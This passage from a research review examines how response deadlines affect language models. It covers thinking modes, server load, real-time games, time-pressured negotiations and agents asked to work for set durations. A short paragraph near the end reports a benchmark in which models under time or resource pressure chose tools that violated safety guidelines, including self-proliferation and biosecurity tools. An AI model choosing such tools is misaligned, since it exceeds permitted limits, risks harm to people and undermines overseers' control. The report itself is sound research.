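With a 2.1-second deadline, 98.8% of the fast answers arrived in time. The advantage of thinking was 0.118 larger at 60 seconds than at 2.1 seconds (98.75% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.172). For Sonnet, it was 0.015 larger, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.045, which includes zero.

The result was similar on a second task, in which Haiku diagnosed equipment faults from six yes-or-no sensor readings. Thinking at medium effort took 21 seconds on average. Its advantage, on that task's own scale, was 3.03 points with a 60-second deadline but only 0.30 with a 10-second deadline, which could easily be due to chance. Lateness can also make a model fail every task. In *ARE* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 34.4% on time-sensitive tasks when every action took one simulated second, and 0% when the time it spent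 generating text counted.

In a real laboratory, the clock starts when a measurement becomes available. Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with timing that started at that point, and preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds. At least 96.5% of answers in both modes then missed the 2.1-second deadline, and thinking had no advantage. The size of this delay is particular to their experiment, because they chose to keep requests at least six seconds apart.

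When the clock started at the request, thinking lost 96% of its advantage with a 2.1-second deadline, even though more than half of its answers arrived in time. The late answers may have been the valuable ones. Each deadline had its own prompt and a new set of answers, so the model may also have answered differently when the prompt allowed less time.

### Multiplying two averages

Engineers often judge a server by how many answers it delivers in time. *VelServe* (2026), a system for scheduling requests to language models, counts the requests per second that meet their deadlines, weighting them equally. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer correctly estimates what the on-time answers are worth only if on-time and late answers have the same average value.

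Let t be the share of answers that arrive in time. Let a be the average gain of the on-time answers over the fallback action, and b the average gain the late answers would have brought. If all answers are valid, then

predicted gain = t × [ta + (1 − t)b]

delivered gain = ta

predicted gain − delivered gain = t(1 − t)(b − a)

If some answers are invalid, the difference is multiplied by the share that are valid.

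Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which half the answers arrive in time and the average gain is 0.2. The predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the on-time answers gain 0.05 and the late ones would have gained 0.35, the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The prediction is therefore too high by 0.075, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075.

The error is zero if every answer is on time or every answer is late. For a given difference in value between on-time and late answers, it is largest when half are late. If quick answers are worth more than slow ones, the prediction is too low. The two averages alone aren't enough to detect the error, because an average gain of 0.2 could also occur if every answer, on time or late, were worth 0.2.

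### Replaying recorded answers

To measure this error, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast answer and one thinking answer from Haiku for each of 1,200 new decisions. Every prompt allowed 60 seconds. They then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times, which changed only which answers arrived in time. They scored each answer by its expected gain over rejecting the sample.

| At a 2.1-second deadline | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
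|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96.3% | 45.3% |
| Average gain, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Average gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Predicted gain | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Delivered gain | 0.049 | 0.023 |

In thinking mode, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones. Thinking mode was predicted to deliver 0.024 more than fast mode, but fast mode delivered 0.025 more.

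Part of this error could come from mixing different kinds of decision. If decisions about one type of sample are both slower and more valuable, late answers will look better in the combined data. The planned test therefore made separate predictions for 12 groups of decisions, each with the same type of sample, number of measurements and collection batch, and averaged them. Thinking's predicted gain fell to 0.047, still twice the actual gain, while fast mode's error was almost zero. Multiplying the averages therefore overestimated thinking's advantage by 0.0241 (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317).

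At 4 seconds, the overestimate was larger, at 0.053, because the answers that were still late had an average gain of 0.387. At 10 seconds, it was negligible because only four of the 1,200 thinking answers were late.

A repeat with 300 new decisions gave an overestimate of 0.0191 at 2.1 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.0039 to 0.0341). Late thinking answers were again worth more, 0.206 against 0.066. But this time, thinking mode delivered 0.025 more than fast mode (interval −0.010 to 0.059). So the evidence that the prediction is too high is fairly good, but it is still unclear which mode is better for Haiku at 2.1 seconds.

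### Why the late answers were worth more

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can skip thinking at low effort. In thinking mode, 540 of the 1,200 answers used no thinking tokens, and almost all the answers that met the 2.1-second deadline were among these 540.

| Thinking tokens | Answers | Share that accepted the sample | Average gain | On time at 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 9% | 0.049 | 96.7% |
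| 1–150 | 206 | 1% | 0.015 | 10.2% |
| 151–400 | 306 | 29% | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 63% | 0.526 | 0% |

The short deadline thus removed nearly all the answers that involved any thinking. An operator who pays for thinking mode under such a deadline mostly gets direct answers, plus a rejection whenever the model starts to reason.

In this task, long chains of thought went with the most valuable answers, though on other tasks they are often a sign that the answer is wrong. This is because an answer's value here depends on what the fallback action would have done. A quick rejection can be correct but worth nothing if the fallback would also have rejected. In thinking mode, Haiku took a median of 4.6 seconds to accept and 2.0 seconds to reject. In fast mode, both took about a second.

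Thinking may not have caused the higher gains, because some decisions may both need more thought and offer more to gain. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared decisions with similar values of |2p − 1|, which measures how close the choice was, late answers still gained 0.194 more on average than on-time answers. But on-time answers gained more in some of the smaller groups, and closeness may not capture everything that makes a decision hard for a language model.

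The fallback action can also change the direction of the error. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted a sample whenever an answer was late. Under this rule, only a rejection could add value, and Haiku's rejections tended to be quick. Multiplying the averages underestimated the advantage of thinking by 0.059 at 4 seconds and 0.027 at 6 seconds. The repeat with 300 decisions also gave underestimates at these deadlines, but the results from the two sets disagreed at 2.1 seconds.

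Lateness was also much more harmful when the fallback was to accept. At 2.1 seconds, thinking delivered 0.222 less than fast mode in the original set, compared with 0.025 less when the fallback was to reject.

### A busy server

Haiku would have met the 35-second limit on the chemical reaction almost every time. Deadlines of that length become a problem when a model is slower or shares its hardware with many other requests. Barazandeh and colleagues tested 8 and 56 simultaneous requests with a 45-second deadline, running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor (GPU).

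| Average for thinking answers | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the request was sent | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Time from sending to the first token | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Time spent generating the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total time | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Tokens per second for each answer | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Tokens per second for the whole server | 140 | 438 |
| Valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

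The server produced three times as many tokens per second in total, but generated each answer at about half the speed. Slower generation accounted for 38 of the 48 extra seconds, and slightly longer answers added less than 2 seconds. Fast answers had only seven tokens, and all met the deadline under both loads.

An operator can't tell from a server's total output whether answers meet their deadlines. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) found that total output kept rising up to 128 simultaneous sessions when the server had no target for response time. An operator who aims for the highest output may therefore choose a load at which most of the valuable answers are late.

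The main source of delay can change with a server's load. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), generation caused most of the delay when few requests ran at once, but waiting in the queue became the main cause as the number grew. Faster generation would have helped most in the test with Qwen3-8B, whereas a system with long queues may need more processors or fewer requests.

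The lost answers lowered thinking mode's average expected score from 0.194 with 8 requests to −0.003 with 56. Fast mode scored 0.281 under both loads, so the gap between the modes widened by 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.255). Even with 8 requests, thinking mode scored lower than fast mode because about a fifth of its answers were late, although its answers were slightly better when time was ignored.

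The researchers designed this load to be severe. In an earlier test, 56 simulated laboratories did not fully occupy the GPU when they sent requests as the work required and the model answered without thinking. The bursts, by contrast, contained mostly requests with thinking, which run for much longer. A commercial service may also spread requests over many processors. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised their request rate to Haiku from one every two seconds to five per second, its median response time did not increase.

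### Choosing a mode and a model

To avoid missing a deadline, a system can request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. It uses the thinking answer if that arrives in time, and the fast answer otherwise. In a replay of recorded answers, this scored 0.0077 higher on average than the better single mode at each deadline (95% confidence interval 0.0013 to 0.0123), but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds showed a gain of 0.0125, but the confidence interval just included zero.

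An operator can also pick a different model. Barazandeh and colleagues compared four Claude models on 480 decisions, split equally among easy, intermediate and hard. A decision was hard if two simple rules based on the quality readings both gave the wrong answer. The table shows each model's average gain over rejection by each of four deadlines. The exact calculation would have gained 0.476.

| Model and mode | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s |
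|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, faster output at twice the price | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

Standard Opus made nearly the best decisions of all with a one-minute deadline, but delivered the least with a 2.1-second deadline. It chose the best action on 88% of the hard decisions, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. Hard decisions made up only 2.5% of the samples before selection, so these averages give them far more weight than they would have in ordinary use.

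The error from multiplying averages differed greatly between models. At 2.1 seconds, multiplying averages overestimated the gain from Haiku's thinking mode by 0.074 and the gain from standard Opus by 0.004, but underestimated the gain from Fable by 0.026. The error rarely led to a worse choice of model. Barazandeh and colleagues used half the decisions to choose a model and mode by each method, then scored the choices on the other half. After subtracting the cost of the model, the results differed in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of those differences was clearly larger than chance would produce.

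## Games that continue while the model reasons

In the simulated laboratory, a model that answered late lost one decision. In a game that keeps running, a late answer also changes the position the model faces next. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls an environment synchronous if it waits for the model's action and real-time if it changes on its own schedule. Language models mostly learn to act in synchronous environments.

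### One move in Frogger

In Frogger, a frog has to cross rows of moving cars. Suppose a model needs 250 tokens to choose each move. In a game that waits, the cars stay still while the model generates those tokens.

1. The model receives the board, on which the square above the frog is free.
2. It reasons for 250 tokens while the cars stand still.
3. It answers "up", and the frog moves onto the square the model has just checked.

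Now suppose the board advances every 100 tokens.

1. The model receives the same board and begins the same reasoning.
2. After 100 tokens it has no answer. Software applies a null action, so the frog stays where it is and the cars move.
3. The same thing happens after 200 tokens.
4. At 250 tokens the model answers "up". The frog moves at the next update, but the model chose the move from a board that is two updates old, and a car may now be in the way.

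A car could also hit the frog during the second or third step, before the model has acted. If the game updated every 300 tokens, the same reasoning would finish in time and the game would in effect be synchronous.

The null action is a fallback whose effect depends on the game. The frog stands still, but in the version of Snake described below, the snake keeps moving in its last direction, possibly into a wall.

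### Reacting and planning at once

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that continue while the model reasons. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, apples disappear after a while, and the snake grows with each one it eats. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup alongside a scripted partner. Each game has three levels of difficulty and advances every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

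They compared two kinds of agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, to choose one move per update. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to work out a series of moves, however many updates that took.

AgileThinker, the paper's own design, runs both models at the same time. Suppose the game advances every 8,000 tokens and V3, the reactive model, has a budget of 2,000. R1 reasons without interruption. After 6,000 tokens' worth of time, V3 receives the latest board and whatever R1 has written so far, and picks a move before the game advances. R1's reasoning may refer to an old board, but a warning that the nearest apple leads into a trap can still be useful several moves later.

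The table shows average scores over the three games, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in each game.

| Difficulty | Tokens per update | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
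| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent always answered in time, so only difficulty affected it. The planning agent was the best of the three at 32,000 tokens per update and nearly useless at 4,000. AgileThinker declined more slowly as games got harder and as tokens per update fell, but it was not always the best. In a repeat with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games at 4,000 tokens, the reactive agent beat AgileThinker slightly in Freeway (0.47 to 0.45) and more clearly in Overcooked (0.52 to 0.45).

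AgileThinker runs two models, so its advantage could have come from the extra computation. When Wen and colleagues made the models take turns, so that together they produced no more tokens per second than a single model, AgileThinker's average score at 8,000 tokens fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. Most of the advantage therefore comes from combining the two kinds of reasoning.

When R1 was forced to answer within each update, its score depended heavily on the token budget. With 4,000 tokens it averaged 0.01, because an interrupted chain of thought usually produced no move. With 8,000 tokens, the same method scored 0.66 on medium Overcooked, compared with 0.37 for V3.

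### Tokens as a clock

Counting time in tokens makes the games reproducible on any hardware, but it is only useful if tokens correspond to seconds. Wen and colleagues timed their games on DeepSeek's public service and fitted a straight line:

T = 0.0473N + 334.55

Here T is the total time in seconds and N is the number of tokens. The line explains 99.86% of the variation, but it is fitted to totals for whole runs. A run with ten times as many tokens will take about ten times as long even if individual answers vary a lot, so the close fit doesn't show that the line can predict whether a single answer will meet a deadline.

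A direct test is more informative. They ran the games with a real update every six minutes, roughly the time needed for 8,000 tokens.

| Agent | Average score, 8,000 tokens per update | Average score, 6 minutes per update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The averages agree well, assuming both tests used medium difficulty. Individual games matched less closely. In Overcooked, for example, the reactive agent scored 0.57 in real time and 0.37 on the token clock. The agreement also holds only while the server's speed is steady, and the server in the laboratory experiment slowed down when it was busy.

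Six minutes per move is also far slower than people play action games like these. Even the shortest interval, 4,000 tokens, lasts about three minutes at this speed.

### The same game, live and paused

Games at ordinary speed are much harder for current models. In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used coding agents to create 100 small visual games that a model plays through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one game, the model has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep drifting. The researchers can slow each game's clock, or pause it while the model reasons, without changing the task.

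OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its xHigh effort setting, solved 9% of the games at normal speed. It solved 17% when the games ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times, 57% at 64 times, and 75% when they paused for each action. So at normal speed it failed at least 66 of the 75 games it could solve with pauses, because of the games' speed rather than the puzzles' difficulty.

Reasoning more helped Astra little when time was short. At normal speed, it solved 8% of games at low effort, one game fewer than at xHigh. The gap between low and xHigh effort grew to 15 points when the games ran 64 times slower (42% versus 57%) and to 17 points with pauses (58% versus 75%).

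When the game runs 64 times slower, a ten-second answer takes only 0.16 seconds of game time, less than a person's typical reaction time. Astra still scored 18 points lower than it did with pauses. Some games apparently remain hard for it whenever the picture keeps changing, however slowly.

For comparison, one author played 20 of the games at normal speed without having seen them before, and solved nine (45%). With one player and 20 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%.

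Weaker models had problems besides time pressure. Qwen3.8-27B solved 1% of the live games and only 2% of versions that Aggarwal and Welleck had changed so that speed didn't matter. Its low live score is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of time pressure.

Pausing a game while the models reason can reverse their ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions in about half a second. Sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed alone was not enough to score well, since the best of the 13 models tested averaged only 16.6.

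Models can also respond slowly without a chain of thought. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) switched off thinking in every model they tested in a shooting game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still took about 3.2 seconds per response. On a level where four copies of it collected coins together, its score fell from 0.78 when the game waited for each response to 0.13 when the game updated every 250 milliseconds and 0.04 when it updated every 40. A simple program with fixed rules scored 0.33 or 0.34 at every speed. Adding memory and several steps of reasoning improved Gemini's performance when the game waited, but worsened it when the game updated every 40 milliseconds.

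### When more effort lowers the score

In the minigames, higher effort brought almost no benefit at normal speed, and it can also do harm. GPT-5 was running at high effort when it scored the 0% that *ARE* reported on time-sensitive tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also gives its scores at lower effort settings. The tasks take place on a simulated smartphone. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

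| GPT-5's effort | Time-sensitive tasks | Tasks that need a long series of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| Low | 2.3% | 52.7% |
| High | 0.0% | 69.2% |

If the five main groups of tasks are equal in size, the time-sensitive scores amount to 25, 11 and 0 successes in 480 attempts as reasoning effort increases. GPT-5 clearly did better with less effort, but it still failed 95% of attempts at minimal effort, so reducing effort is hardly a solution. At high effort, lateness was a large part of the problem, since GPT-5 could do about a third of these tasks when generation time didn't count.

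Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, scoring 8.5% with thinking and 8.1% without. Froger and colleagues found that thinking made it write more at each step but take fewer steps, so the total time may have stayed about the same.

### Training with the clock running

None of these models had been trained under the time pressure they faced. Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of such training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to train it on three tasks each in Frogger and Snake, and kept a fourth task in each game for testing.

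The model plays real-time games during training, so it loses when it reasons for too long. It also receives each new board while it is still reasoning, instead of only after it has acted, and can change its mind about a move that has become dangerous. Finally, the games start slowly and speed up. The interval begins at 1,600 tokens and shrinks by a constant proportion every 40 training steps until it reaches the target at step 640:

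interval after n steps = 1,600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (target / 1,600)^(1/16)

The brackets mean rounding down. For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.81, so the interval is still 283 tokens halfway through training.

They compared this with training on ordinary games that wait for the model to act, and with budget forcing, which made the model act before every update but never let it reason for longer than one interval.

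When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, the full method lost 18% of its reward on the familiar tasks and 31% on the new ones. The model trained with budget forcing lost 43% and 54%, and the model trained in games that wait for it to reason lost at least 97% on both. AgileThinker, built on that last model, lost 60% on familiar tasks and 52% on new ones, but its reward was much lower to begin with. The interval did not affect a model that Schneider and colleagues trained to act without reasoning, but its scores were low throughout.

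The full method and budget forcing used the same interval in training and testing, so each apparently had a separately trained model for each speed. The model from waiting games was not trained at any of these speeds. The percentages therefore show how well a model can learn to play at a known speed. They don't quite test how one model performs as a game speeds up, and a model trained at an interval of 400 tokens might do much worse if the interval suddenly dropped to 50.

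### What each part of the training added

Schneider and colleagues added the three parts one at a time in Snake to separate their effects. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Real-time games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
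| And new boards during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| And a gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising in real time accounted for most of the gain, 48 points on average. Seeing new boards during reasoning added 10 points, mostly at 200 tokens, and the gradual increase in speed added 17.

The last two parts seem to depend on each other. At 100 tokens on the familiar tasks, new boards added only 3 points, but gradually increasing the speed then added another 33. Perhaps a model that trains at high speed from the beginning never reasons for long enough to learn how to use a new board. This is hard to confirm because no version had the gradual increase without the new boards. The benefit of the gradual increase didn't carry over well to the unfamiliar task at the highest speed, 50 tokens, where it added just 3 points.

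### Losing by acting and by not acting

In the new Frogger task, the frog has to cross the road and come back. It can die because the model moves it in front of a car, or because a car hits it while the model is still reasoning. Schneider and colleagues counted both kinds of death.

| Training | Tokens per update | Won | Lost by acting | Lost by not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting games | 400 | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% |
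| Waiting games | 200 | 8.0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Waiting games | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Budget forcing | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Budget forcing | 200 | 27.8% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Budget forcing | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Full method | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Full method | 200 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Full method | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model trained on games that wait for each move had learned to play Frogger well. All its losses came from answering too late rather than from choosing bad moves. At 50 tokens, though, it must have had few chances to choose badly, since a car usually reached it first. An evaluator who looked only at its 0% score might wrongly conclude that it couldn't work out how to cross a road.

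Budget forcing prevented late answers but led to bad ones. Its success rate dropped from 97% at 400 tokens to 28% at 200, which suggests that many moves on this task need more than 200 tokens of reasoning. The full method still won 92% of games at 200 tokens. It had no fixed budget per move, so it could reason through several updates when the frog was safe and answer quickly when it wasn't.

That is how Schneider and colleagues interpret the result, but the wins and losses don't show it directly. The model might have learned shorter reasoning for every move. Comparing the number of tokens it used on safe and dangerous boards would distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one small model in simple grid games, and in most physical settings the clock can't be sped up gradually.

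### Preparing without retraining

A model can prepare for a fast game without changes to its weights. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, it wrote scripts that watched the screen and acted between its own responses. For the drifting keyboard, its script found each key by comparing images and clicked within 200 milliseconds. With code, Astra's success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. In games changed so that speed didn't matter, code added only 8 percentage points, so most of the gain probably came from acting faster.

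Using a program to choose moves works only if the model can put the right response into it. Wen and colleagues had R1 write code to play their games. In medium Freeway at 8,000 tokens per update, its programs scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 for its planned moves, because a simple search can find a safe path through traffic. In Snake, its programs looked only a few moves ahead and scored 0.21 even with 32,000 tokens per update, while its planned moves scored 0.96.

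A slow model can also prepare instructions for a fast one before play begins. In a method by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures between games, tested corrections in paused copies of the games, and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button in Mario before jumping again. Jev then played alone with these instructions in its prompt. After two rounds, its average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and it improved in all six types of game.

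Sol seems to have needed practice to write useful instructions. After one round, Jev averaged 13.1 with instructions that Sol wrote from Jev's failures alone, slightly below its original score. The average reached 19.4 when Sol could test its corrections in paused games and check them with Jev playing at full speed. With only one of these tests, it was 14.1 or 13.1. The same instructions raised the average of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1. About four fifths of that gain came from one obstacle game, Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5.

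## Agents told how much time they have

An agent that knows only that it has five minutes can't see time passing, unlike a model playing Frogger, which can see that the cars have moved when it reasons too long. The agent has to estimate how much time has passed, or check a clock if it has one, and then change what it does.

### A negotiation with a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and holiday. Each agent had a private table of points for every option. The tables weighted the issues differently, so both agents could gain by conceding on issues worth fewer points to them. Either could also walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

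The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. This limit covered the models' response time plus simulated speaking time at 150 words per minute. Every agent learned the total time and the speaking rate at the start, but none had a clock. In one condition, each message from the other side also came with the number of seconds left. The main results are for the GPT-5.1 model used in ChatGPT in late 2025.

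| Time limit | Deals, total time stated once | Deals, seconds left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 300 seconds | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| 360 seconds | 11 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

The agents made much the same offers in both conditions. The last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 they would get if both walked away. But agents with updates were much more willing to accept. For offers worth the same to the recipient under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher. An extra 1,000 points doubled the odds, so the updates had about the same effect as improving the offer by 2,600 points.

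The simulated speaking time does not explain the result. When Sehgal and colleagues removed it and shortened the limits, updates raised the share of pairs that reached a deal from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds. At limits of 120 seconds or more, every pair reached a deal with or without updates.

### Turns, reminders and urgency

The same model almost never failed when the limit was a number of turns. With 5 to 9 messages allowed, 98% to 100% of pairs reached a deal, and in each of the five negotiations that failed, one side deliberately walked away. Agents with a time limit and no updates exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so most had enough turns to make a deal. But a turn limit is easier in other ways, because an agent can count the messages in front of it and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one.

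In another condition, every message included the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" but no figure for the time left. Agents made more deals in this condition than with the countdown, most clearly at 360 seconds. The warning is partly an instruction, so an agent may know that time is short and still not decide to accept a deal.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two more kinds of help. In one, they repeated the original time limit at every turn. In the other, they told the agent, before each message, to estimate the time left by counting the words so far and dividing by 2.5 words per second. The results had shifted since the first experiment, so the researchers ran new comparisons alongside each test. Each figure below is the share of 300 negotiations that ended in a deal.

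| Help at each turn | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder test: none | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Reminder test: original limit repeated | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Reminder test: seconds left | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Estimate test: none | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Estimate test: agent's own estimate | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Estimate test: seconds left | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

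Repeating the limit helped much less than a countdown, so the agents had not simply forgotten the deadline. Estimating the time left helped GPT-5.1 more than being told the true figure. The estimate was bound to be too high, because the rule of 2.5 words per second counts speaking time but not the time the model takes to respond. At that rate, GPT-5.1's average of 627 words takes 251 seconds, most of the average limit of 300. GPT-5-mini's 378 words take only 151 seconds, so the rule would miss about half of the time it used.

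That omission can't fully explain why estimating failed to help GPT-5-mini. Without speaking time, it reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations when it made no estimate, and in only 21% to 60% when it did. The calculation itself may have taken too long, since GPT-5-mini already wrote about 1,500 reasoning tokens per message. GPT-4.1 writes no chain of thought and had to reply in a fixed format, so it had nowhere to do the calculation. Its 12-point gain may have come from the mention of time in the instruction.

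Time updates clearly raised the number of deals in five of the ten combinations of model and setting. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B made a deal in 31% of negotiations both with and without updates, but its final offers averaged only 9,108 and 6,457 points for the two sides combined, about what they would get by walking away or less. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens per message and typically ran out of time after two messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals in any condition, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of time.

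Sehgal and colleagues cite studies from 1986 to 1998 in which human negotiators conceded more as a deadline approached and agreements clustered near it. Time pressure also led to failed negotiations when each side cared only about its own result, and the agents in this experiment were prompted to maximise their own points. When updated on the time left, the agents became more willing to accept offers, as people do. It is unclear whether they also conceded more, because a concession can move points from one side to the other without changing the total. The experiment did not test people, who might also miss many of the deadlines without a clock.

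### Pressure in the wording of a prompt

Urgent wording can also shorten a single answer. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six models 2,017 questions on common sense, school mathematics and science, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The urgent sentence made answers shorter but no less accurate, although Sehgal and colleagues note that the effect varied by model and question difficulty. The models faced no actual deadline, so they could shorten their explanations without cutting reasoning they needed.

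*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how pressure in a prompt affects patience. Seven models chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and their choices gave a discount rate k. In the usual formula, a reward A after D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

At k = 0.006, the highest of the models' normal medians, $100 in 30 days is worth about $85 now. In a fresh conversation, wording that put the model under pressure multiplied k by 2.8 on average, which would lower that value to about $66. When the same wording followed an earlier set of answers in the same conversation, k was 12.6 times as high as in those answers, which would lower the value to about $31.

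A model that has just answered may take a second, more urgent request as a hint that the user wants a different answer. The paper similarly concludes that most of the effect is a response to a cue in the conversation, not a loss of self-control. The wording had no effect on three of the seven models in a fresh conversation. The urgent message in the negotiations also appeared repeatedly within one conversation, so it may have worked partly as this kind of cue.

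Pressure can also change which tools an agent chooses. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated tools in four areas of risk: cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. Under pressure such as time limits or scarce resources, the models became much more likely to choose tools that violated safety guidelines. They also chose such tools more often when the tools' names did not make the harm obvious. Time limits were one of several kinds of pressure, so the overall increase does not show the effect of a deadline alone.

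### Working for as long as the user asks

A user may want an agent to keep working for an hour, not just to finish within one. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents work for as long as they are asked to, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks that ranged from science questions to programming and automated research. Each agent did each task three times and was asked to work for a different length of time on each attempt. Each requested time was typically four times the previous one, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. Unlike the negotiators, these agents could check a clock.

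The models tested were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The typical error is expressed as a factor, so a run that lasts half or twice the requested time is off by a factor of 2.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |
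| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |

The 5% margin is strict for short requests. An agent given 75 seconds has to stop within 3.75 seconds of the target, and most of Astra's misses were small overruns.

The within-task slope measures how much an agent changes its runtime when the request for the same task changes. It is the value b in

log(runtime) = a + b × log(request)

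where a differs from task to task. If b is 1, a request for 16 times as long produces a run 16 times as long. If b is 0, the request has no effect. In general, the runtime grows by a factor of 16ᵇ, which is 1.9 for Fable, 5.0 for Sol and 12.1 for Astra.

Fitting one line to all tasks would give a slope of 0.59 and make Fable look far more responsive. The hypothetical agent below has almost the same slope, even though it ignores its instructions completely.

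| Task | Requested minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Science question | 1, 4 and 16 | 3 each time |
| Programming project | 16, 64 and 256 | 48 each time |

The slope is 0 within each task, but a single line through these six points has a slope of 0.6 because the project has longer requests and also takes longer.

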